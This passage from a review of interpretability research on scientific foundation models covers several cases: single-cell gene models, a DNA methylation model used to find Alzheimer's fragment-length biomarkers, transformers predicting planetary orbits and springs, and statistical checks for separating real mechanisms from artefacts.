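Geneformer uses at least some of these features. Kendiukhov zeroed 50 annotated features in layer 11, one at a time, and compared the effect on predictions for genes that fit the annotation with the effect on predictions for all other genes. The median ratio of the first effect to the second was 2.36. In scGPT it was 0.98, so the two effects were about equal, but in that experiment he had to give every gene the same activity level because the original values had not been saved.

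The test of regulation used cells in which a laboratory had suppressed one of 100 genes, including 48 transcription factors from TRRUST. Kendiukhov ran these cells through Geneformer and found that, for 92 of the 100 genes, at least one feature in layer 11 responded differently than in normal cells. But only three of the 48 transcription factors had responding features that were enriched for the factor's known targets, which the study reports as 6.2% specificity.

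This rate is the share of transcription factors, not of features. It rests on only three successes out of 48, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Retraining the SAEs on cells from several tissues raised the count to five, but five factors gained specificity and three lost it, which looks more like chance than improvement. Kendiukhov infers that Geneformer, not the SAEs, limits the result. But the rate would also be low if TRRUST lacked many real targets, or if 20 cells per suppressed gene were too few to reveal the responses.

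The test is also narrower than its name suggests. Geneformer received cells that had already reacted to the suppression, so it did not have to predict their reaction. A failure means that no responding feature grouped a factor's known targets together.

### Links between features

Two follow-ups traced how features affect one another. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) removed 120 annotated Geneformer features one at a time and found 52,116 sizeable changes in later features. When the removed feature and the changed feature both had annotations, they shared one in 53% of cases. Some links resemble textbook biology. For instance, removing a DNA repair feature in the first layer strongly reduced a later feature for the kinetochore, the structure that helps pull chromosomes apart during division. Cells with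 damaged DNA do stop dividing, but repair and division genes are also active in the same cells, so the model may have learned only that they occur together.

CRISPRi data were again a harder test. The traced links gave the right direction of change in 56.4% of comparisons, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced all 4,065 active features in one layer, not just the annotated ones. Eight of the 20 features with the most connections had no annotation, compared with 46% of all features in the layer, so studies that start from annotated features miss some of the most influential ones. Features also overlapped heavily in what they did. Removing three features from the same biological pathway together had only about 59% of the sum of their separate effects. In this model,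 finding no effect from removing a single feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature does nothing.

All four of these studies have the same author and share much of their data, so they are not independent confirmations of one another.

### A circuit for one heart cell

Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a different kind of model, Cell2Sentence. It lists a cell's genes by name, most active first, and gives the list to a language model. The team trained transcoders on each of the language model's MLPs and traced how it labelled one heart cell as endothelial, the type that lines blood vessels. The circuit included features for VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, genes closely associated with endothelial cells.

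This shows that the circuit contains sensible markers, but a marker need not regulate anything. VWF was the second gene in the model's input list, and the model had also trained on abstracts of biology papers, so it may have learned the association from text. Hosokawa and colleagues did not remove the circuit's features to see whether the label changed, so the study does not show whether the model relies on this circuit. They also did not compare the circuit with experiments that suppressed a gene, so the study does not show whether the circuit reflects regulation.

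The transcoders also reproduced the original MLPs only roughly. Replacing the MLPs with them raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, meaning the probability it gave to the correct next piece of text fell by a factor of about nine on average. Of 20 randomly chosen features, seven responded consistently to a particular gene or gene family. Many of the rest responded to fragments of gene names, such as a final "2".

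### From a blood sample to fragment length

Pleiades is a model of DNA built by the company Prima Mente. When cells die, enzymes cut up their DNA, and some of the pieces end up in the blood. Many of these pieces carry methylation, chemical tags whose pattern differs between cell types. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest version, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA with and without these tags.

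Prima Mente added a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease. It combines Pleiades's embeddings of a person's DNA fragments, first by region of the genome and then for the whole person. The classifier was trained on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, an analysis of what the classifier relied on.

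Probes on the last layer could predict a fragment's methylation and length, but recovered less about where in the genome it came from. Goodfire then trained an SAE on that layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

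Fragment length is a biologically plausible signal. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which shield it from the enzymes that cut it. About 147 base pairs wrap around each spool, and a short linker brings the typical fragment to 167. An excess of shorter fragments could mean that the DNA was less well protected or that cells had died in an unusual way. Researchers already use fragment lengths to look for cancer.

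Goodfire also plotted the embeddings along three principal components and found that fragments of increasing length trace a U. This adds little, since the U could be a phantom oscillation, like those suspected in the nuclear embeddings. The post also calls the point at 167 base pairs a minimum of curvature in one place and a peak in another.

The more useful step was to set Pleiades aside and test fragment length directly:

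1. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidates.
2. It ranked the regions within each person, so that a shift affecting all of someone's fragments would cancel out.
3. It repeated the selection of useful candidates on 100 resampled versions of the training group and kept the 11 that came up at least 90 times.
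4. It fitted a logistic regression, which adds up the 11 measures with fixed weights and converts the total into a probability of disease.

Goodfire tested this classifier on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA. Goodfire also built other classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. AUROC is the chance that a random patient scores higher than a random person without the disease.

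| Measures used | AUROC in OPTIMA | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result for fragment length is promising, because the interval excludes 0.5 and the classifier had not been fitted to these people. But the intervals for length and methylation overlap considerably, so 25 people are too few to establish that length is the better signal. Goodfire also scored at least six combinations of measures on the same 25 people, so the highest score is probably somewhat inflated.

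The team also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and it scored 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that failed to transfer to a new dataset would give the same result.

In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced $150 million of new funding, Goodfire called the biomarkers "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The evidence does not yet support "major". Goodfire is more careful in its research post, where it calls the work an early proof of concept and warns that fragment length may track a confounder instead of the disease. Another company page, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, says experimental validation is still under way and a publication will follow.

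### What replication would need

To replicate the result, another laboratory would need only the 11 measures, their weights and a set of blood samples, not access to Pleiades or its proprietary training data. It should fix the measures, weights, samples and threshold for a positive result before looking at any diagnoses. *The dangers of data double dipping in assessing the classification accuracies*, a preprint on blood tests for Alzheimer's, examines how building and evaluating a model on the same data can inflate its apparent performance.

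The new group would have to be much larger. By a standard formula, about 300 people, half of them with the disease, would narrow the uncertainty around 0.78 to roughly 0.05 either way. They should also come from several hospitals. OPTIMA is an Oxford project, and the way a clinic handles blood can change fragment lengths, because white blood cells that burst in the tube release their own DNA. Processing patients' and controls' samples identically would help rule out differences caused by handling. The group should include people with other dementias, since a doctor needs to distinguish these from Alzheimer's. Pleiades is already in use in a clinical study at 15 British sites, according to the trade magazine GEN, and that study might be able to supply such samples.

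Any single result in this area warrants caution. *Delineating blood DNA methylation biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease* (2025) discusses why studies of methylation in blood have produced inconsistent findings and calls for more uniform methods. Studies of fragment length could also produce inconsistent findings.

### Why diagnosis was the easier question

Pleiades produced a useful signal partly because a diagnostic test needs only a correlation. Short fragments may be a distant consequence of Alzheimer's and still help detect it, as long as the link holds in new patients. Gene regulation concerns what happens when someone intervenes in a cell, and a network can become very good at filling in missing data from undisturbed cells without representing the effects of interventions. Nothing in the Goodfire study suggests that Pleiades represents the causes of Alzheimer's any better than Geneformer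 represents the causes of gene activity.

The classifier built on Pleiades was also trained on diagnoses, so its strongest features were bound to relate to the difference between patients and controls. Geneformer, by contrast, was never trained to predict the effect of suppressing a gene. Researchers can measure fragment length without the network, as they can the pattern of corrections that Richardson and colleagues found in their nuclear model. In both biological cases, a simple statistic explained much of the result. Goodfire was looking for such a statistic, whereas in the single-cell studies it showed that the attention weights added nothing beyond it.

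Kendiukhov proposes training on disturbed cells, which should help if undisturbed cells are the problem. *Central Dogma Transformer II* (2026) describes a model trained on 60,505 K562 cells in which CRISPRi had targeted 447 places in the genome, and reports that the model's attention maps recover known regulatory structure. Geneformer's late layers also match known regulation to some extent, so a more telling test is whether such maps predict the effects of new interventions better than a gene's variance does.

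## Does a network that predicts motion learn the laws of motion?

Planetary motion is easier to check than gene regulation, because physicists know the laws behind it. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation,

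F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers tides and falling stones, about which Kepler's ellipses give no information. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned something like either account, or neither.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system with one to ten planets. The network receives the positions of the star and planets, recorded either every week or every six months, and predicts the next positions. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network has a separate embedding for each bin, much as the nuclear networks have one for each proton number.

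On solar systems withheld from training, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the positions. The mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times lower than the error from assuming that nothing moved.

### Testing how the network extrapolates

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics by studying how it extrapolates from a little new data, rather than by looking inside it. A probe might have read out velocities or masses without showing that the network uses them. Any learning method must fill the gaps between its examples, and the way it tends to fill them is its inductive bias. If a network has organised orbits by their Newtonian state, it should make similar predictions for two orbits in nearly the same state on any new task that depends on that state.

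Their inductive bias probe works like this:

1. Choose the state that matters according to the theory. For a planet and its star, this is six numbers: the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity.
2. Make up many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the state. For the orbits, there were 100 datasets of 100 examples, each labelled with a different linear function of the six numbers.
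3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Compare the copies' predictions for pairs of new inputs.

For orbits *i* and *j*, the measure is

I(i, j) = −average of (m(i) − m(j))²

where m(i) is one copy's prediction for orbit *i* and the average is over all the copies. Suppose three copies predict 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for one orbit and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 for another. I is then about −0.007, so the network treats the two orbits almost alike. If the second set of predictions were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, I would be −0.33.

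No value of I is correct in itself, so the researchers compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. They found little agreement between the two. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

This is evidence against a Newtonian inductive bias, but a network with a poor score may still have learned something about the state. In the same paper's example from the board game Othello, the state is the board and the input is the list of moves so far. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating alike move lists that lead to the same board and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. When both then learned to report which player had more pieces, the one trained on games reached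 95.6% accuracy and the other 75.4%. Training on games had taught the first transformer something useful about the board that the two scores did not capture.

The Othello networks also hint at what networks learn instead of the full state. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the right one. Predicting the next move in training only requires knowing which moves are legal.

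### Nonsensical laws of gravitation

In the second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network to predict force in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They used symbolic regression to search for a formula that linked its predictions to the masses and the distance, and repeated the search on five samples that they call galaxies.

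| Source | Force is proportional to |
| --- | --- |
| Newton | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

As a check, they repeated the procedure with a simple oracle that finds the two most similar known states and uses their forces. The search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

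They conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table doesn't support this. According to the paper's appendix, the five formulas come from one fine-tuned network and five random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, so the network was applying the same function each time. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple rule, it will probably return a different bad formula for each draw. The results show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't establish what rule, if any, the predictions follow.

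A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, since gravity pulls a heavier planet harder but the planet is also harder to move, so nobody could calculate the force from the positions alone. The researchers allowed for this by rescaling the forces in the solar system test so that each planet's mass cancelled out, and by supplying the true force at two points of every test orbit in the larger test. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be calculated from the bodies' motion. The recovered formula was again wrong, with the force proportional to m₁/eʳ. The network therefore does seem to have failed, though its task was to learn the law from a few examples of a quantity it had never had to predict before.

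### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the training set-up and propose three changes.

The first concerns the bins. Every bin starts with a random embedding, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours, as the nuclear networks did with proton numbers. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its embedding with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. In small experiments on sine waves, the error of this map followed

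1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues call a poor map a deal breaker, because a network without accurate distances cannot compute gravity. That seems too strong for a network that predicted positions almost perfectly. It may store distances in a form that a linear probe misses, as they acknowledge.

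They removed the bins and gave the network the coordinates directly. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. A likely reason is that small errors build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, and bins round some of them away. So they also added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size tested.

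Forces stood out only after the third change, which let the network see fewer past positions. The table shows the best R² that linear probes achieved in any layer.

| Quantity | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force: its strength and components | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse: its axes, elongation and direction | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. With two positions, it represents the force. The reason is easy to see from a standard approximation for short time steps:

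r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt²

Here *a* is the acceleration, or force divided by mass. Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration is 1/r², and the time step is 0.2. If its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), the first two terms give (1.020, 0.199), which is where the planet would be if it moved in a straight line. Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

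The same formula makes the probe result less impressive. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing something close to the force, and anyone could calculate the force from the network's inputs and output by rearranging the terms, so the high R² partly follows from accurate prediction. It is also only Readout-grade evidence, because Liu and colleagues did not alter the represented force and check whether the predicted orbit changed.

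Their task was also easier, because all their stars pull equally hard and all their time steps are the same length. In the original data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. A network cannot work out a star's mass from two positions, so one limited to two positions would have predicted badly. Half of the sequences also had six-month steps. A planet 0.3 times as far from a sun-like star as Earth is from the sun completes about three orbits in that time, so the present force on it is a poor guide to its next position. Fitting an ellipse is the sensible method for such data. Even in the simpler data, networks given longer histories predicted more accurately.

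The reply shows that a transformer can represent gravitational force when the set-up favours it, so the earlier failure probably isn't a general limit of transformers. Vafa and colleagues had tested how their network extrapolated after fine-tuning, but Liu and colleagues describe them as having found that forces were missing from its internal representations. The reply does not repeat the extrapolation test, so whether the new networks would pass it is unknown. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* also claims that the law is "impossible to learn" without suitable inductive biases, which a few failed set-ups cannot establish.

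### A weight on a spring

Ziming Liu had earlier worked on a more hopeful case. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024), the task is to predict the motion of a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring:

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0

Here x is the position, each dot stands for a rate of change, γ is the strength of the damping and ω₀ sets how fast the weight oscillates. The network receives x and the velocity v at a series of times and predicts the next pair. The researchers trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and widths from 2 to 32, mostly to study springs without damping.

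They considered three numerical methods a network might use. All three depend on a two-by-two matrix, A, that turns the current position and velocity into their rates of change.

| Method | How it finds the next state | Quantity to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear multistep | Combines several past states and their rates of change | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | Adds up corrections based on higher rates of change | (AΔt)³ |
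| Matrix exponential | Multiplies the latest state by one exact matrix | e^(AΔt) |

Without damping, the exact matrix gives the next position as

x cos(ω₀Δt) + (v/ω₀) sin(ω₀Δt)

If x = 1, v = 0 and ω₀ = 1, the position after a time step of 1 is 0.54, and a Taylor expansion up to the third power gives 0.5. After a step of 3, the true position is −0.99 and the same expansion gives −3.5. The training data included time steps as long as a full oscillation, so only the exact matrix is accurate over the whole range.

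Kantamneni and colleagues set four criteria for saying that a network uses a method. They first tried these criteria on networks that learn to multiply by an unknown number. The first two criteria are correlational, and the researchers regard the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence.

| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
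| A probe can read out the quantity (best R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| More accurate networks encode it better (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| It explains the variance of the activations (best R²) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks still beat guessing with activations rebuilt from it | 44% | 44% | 72% |

For the last criterion, they replaced a layer's activations with ones calculated from the quantity alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still did better than always guessing the average, and their errors were about a tenth of those with the other methods. They also rebuilt the activations with a different time step to see whether the predictions would change to match, and the matrix exponential again worked best. The other methods' moderate scores may be by-products of the matrix exponential, because artificial activations made only from it gave those methods similar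 scores on the first and third criteria.

This is good Effect-grade evidence that many of the networks represent the exact rule for one step. It is less clear whether that rule counts as a "known numerical method". Kantamneni and colleagues thought a transformer was unlikely to use the textbook solution of the equation, but for a single step that solution and the matrix exponential are the same formula, so their tests cannot distinguish them. They also did not trace how the network computes the matrix from earlier positions and velocities.

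The result was much weaker for springs with damping. The best R² for reading out the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter of the variance in the activations. The researchers had shortened the time steps for this experiment, which makes approximate methods more accurate, so the networks may have used one that the researchers did not test for. However, networks trained only on springs that swing before they stop could also predict heavily damped springs, which return to rest without swinging. This suggests a general rule, since the textbook formulas for the two cases look quite different but the same equation of motion produces both.

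Later studies have examined related networks without repeating the experiment. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) gave a single attention head the last two positions of a damped spring. The next position is the sum of these two, each multiplied by a coefficient. Attention weights are always positive, so one head can only give both positions the same sign. The head learned the motion of a stiff spring sampled 25 times a second, for which both coefficients are negative (−0.44 and −0.98), but failed on a softer spring, for which one is positive and the other negative. Two heads could learn the softer spring's motion. An architecture can therefore prevent a network from learning a simple law for reasons unrelated to the data, at least when the network is this small.

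Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained two-layer transformers on one system and tested them on another, using 100 pairs of systems. They argue that the networks count how often each recent pattern of values leads to each next value, rather than estimating rates of change. These counts give a table of probabilities for moving from one state to another (an approximate transfer operator). The main patterns in the networks' predicted transitions matched those of the true system, but any accurate forecaster would show this match. The more informative result is that errors shrank with the length of the history at about the rate expected from counting. Like the matrix exponential, such a table can be used to predict the system's next state but does not describe the forces acting on it.

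### Success without accurate dynamics

A network can learn to control a system without accurately predicting its behavior several steps ahead. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested networks that learn an internal state and predict how each action will change it. In one task, the network moves a cart to swing up a pole and balance it. The researchers ran the internal state forward without new observations and compared it with the state the network inferred from what really happened. A network called TD-MPC2 could solve the task from either true positions and velocities or images, but the agreement after ten steps was 97.4% with the former and 29.6% with images.

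The parts of the network trained on rewards were compensating for errors in the predicted states. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed those parts and chose actions using the predicted states alone, the performance of the image-based version dropped sharply. In a control where the internal state was perfect and only the predicted changes were noisy, probes still recovered every physical quantity exactly. Recovering positions and velocities from a network therefore doesn't show that it correctly predicts how they change.

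According to their abstract, none of the networks solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment. However, one variant, a network called LeWM that was given true positions and velocities, came very close. It still agreed with reality at 99.9% after 30 steps, and it solved the cart task. Performance in these experiments depended heavily on what the network observed.

### Explaining the model or the world

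Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) conclude in *From Observation to Insight* that interpretability research "is about interpreting the model, not the world". They cite the orbit network and the cell models that track co-expression instead of gene regulation. Training rewards a network for accurate predictions, and many internal computations can produce the same predictions, so the computation researchers find in a trained network need not match the process that generated the data. They propose building networks out of reusable mechanisms from the start, each specifying some variables and how they change, and favouring explanations that need few mechanisms.

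The orbit studies support the first part of this argument, and the reply supports it better than the original. Planets obey the same law whether a network is given two past positions or a hundred, yet the quantities the networks represented best changed from forces to ellipses. Someone who examined only the second network would have found no reason to think of gravity, so a network's solution can describe a real regularity, such as elliptical orbits, without describing its cause.

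The nuclear helix is also largely a fact about the model. It disappeared when Kitouni and colleagues trained without weight decay or left out binding energy, though neither change affects the nuclei themselves. The separate corrections for protons and neutrons are harder to reconcile with Posner and colleagues' argument. Richardson and colleagues noticed that the network's late components split in this way, then confirmed the pattern in the errors that an ordinary physics model, without a network, makes on measured nuclei. Interpreting a network can therefore suggest a hypothesis about nature, but cannot establish it without other evidence.

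The orbit studies also illustrate a difficulty with the proposed remedy. Liu and colleagues got their network to represent forces by limiting it to two past positions, and they chose two because they knew that Newton's law relates force to acceleration. Posner and colleagues hope that more general pressures, such as a preference for a small number of reusable mechanisms, can replace such knowledge. They offer this as a blueprint and acknowledge that the methods closest to it have succeeded mainly on synthetic benchmarks and on physical systems whose equations were already known.

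## How can a real mechanism be told from an artefact?

Symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not the data follow any rule. Many interpretability methods can similarly produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain.

Neuroscientists showed in 2009 how an analysis can find a pattern that isn't there. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods that were common at the time. Some spots in the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

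*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The usual test system is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

### Explanations of untrained networks

The paper's main examples come from text models. In one, the researchers trained linear probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. They then gave BERT new random weights 100 times and trained probes on each copy. But at no layer did the probes on the trained BERT do significantly better than those on the random copies.

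A network with random weights scrambles its input but preserves much of the information. The words "terrible" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with which label. Comparing the probe's accuracy with chance therefore doesn't separate what the network computes from what was already in its input.

In another text model, Pythia, the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised the later layers. Probes for the latitude and longitude of named places reached an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone and about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though the difference was clearly significant by the last layers. In the chess network Leela, the look-ahead probe did far better on the trained network than on a random copy, which is evidence that the probe was detecting something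 learned.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples that activated it, then tried to use the description to recognise further examples. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

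Many features of the random networks responded to just one word, such as "small" or "tasks". When Heap and colleagues gave a word a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found that the number of different words activating each feature tended to grow from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed low in random ones, a difference that the standard scores did not reflect.

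This result may not carry over fully to networks trained on other data. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on networks that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. They checked the features against facts about the board, such as whether a knight is on f3. According to Heap and colleagues, these SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. This is probably because a list of moves does not state where the pieces are, so a network has to compute their positions. Random networks are probably most misleading when the quantity of interest is already easy to read from the input.

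In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained networks, the text models Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and restricted the SAEs instead. They held part of each SAE at or near random values while training the rest. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for targeted edits, compared with 0.72.

One of the restrictions is looser than it sounds, and an SAE can learn a good deal within it. It allowed each direction to move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

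The same team's test on artificial activations, built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, is harder to dismiss. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the features they were built from.

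### When causal tests fail too

Causal methods can also find algorithms in untrained networks if researchers give them enough freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined a method for testing whether a network uses a proposed algorithm. Suppose a network receives four items and has to say whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" are both true or both false. A researcher might propose that the network first works out whether the first two match. The researcher then trains an alignment map, a function that transforms the activations so that one part of them stands for this intermediate answer. The proposal passes if copying that part from one run into another changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

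With a sufficiently complex map, the proposed algorithm predicted the output of a small network with random weights over 80% of the time. This network processed lists of numbers, so the problem extends beyond text. In Pythia models with random weights, an algorithm that works out which of two people in a sentence receives something predicted the output 100% of the time. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some map aligns the two.

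A map this flexible can do the computing itself, just as a very flexible probe can. With only linear maps, the alignment followed Pythia's real ability much more closely. The flexible maps also failed on sentences with names they had not seen in training. The Sokoban, chess and folding studies mostly copied or edited activations without training such a map, so this objection does not apply to most of their experiments.

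### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what forms it may take, and how they will score its errors. The score of an explanation *e* is then

L(e) = average over questions of D(network's answer, e's answer)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. For a linear probe, the question is which label goes with a set of activations, the permitted explanations are linear functions, and D counts wrong labels. For a circuit, the question might be what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is switched off.

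Researchers should also report how much the result varies and test it against stated alternatives. If they run the same analysis on B random networks and *k* of them score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

Twenty random networks can be enough to meet the usual 5% threshold, because if none of them does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also randomise a single block to test whether the result depends on what that block learned, or shuffle the labels to test whether the probe could have fitted any labels.

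Such a test could show how closely the components in Kitouni and colleagues' network would match physics terms by chance. A random walk would be a suitable comparison for the waves that principal component analysis can create.

The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so the test cannot show that a particular explanation is right. The paper considers the deeper problem to be non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. More evidence of the same kind does not help to choose between them.

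### Many circuits for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The following hand-built network computes it twice:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(a − b)

h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

output = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄

An output above 0.5 means "true".

| a, b | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
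| 1, 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two units alone give the right answer for every input, using the algorithm "at least one, but not both". The last two alone also do, using "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". In total, six of the 16 possible subsets of the four units give the right answer for every input. Choosing the smallest circuit does not identify a single algorithm, because the two smallest are the same size.

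A single circuit can also have several interpretations. In the first pair, h₁ is active if at least one input is 1, and h₂ is active if both are. The output step could mean "h₁ is active and h₂ is not" or "h₁ and h₂ differ". The two readings disagree only if h₂ is active without h₁, and no input produces that state.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted alternative explanations of how small trained networks work. One network had learned XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They tried every possible circuit in it and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates and found about 536 per circuit on average, or roughly 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. They tested each placement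 by copying activations between runs, and 159 passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues found that as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had just one. Multiple explanations also fit untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

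These counts overstate how much the explanations differ. For one circuit, the researchers list all 24 interpretations, and the first two differ only in the gate assigned to the output unit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Still, the two conflicting accounts of the networks that combine shuffles show that the problem also occurs outside toy cases.

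### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, as long as it helps people predict and control what the network does. Physicists, for instance, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions.

This reply is reasonable, but it sets a higher standard than it may seem to. If h₁ were removed, the XOR network would still get all four inputs right, because h₃ and h₄ would take over. Someone who knew only the first circuit would expect the network to fail on (1, 0) and (0, 1). The explanation reproduces the network's normal behaviour but fails to predict the effect of an edit.

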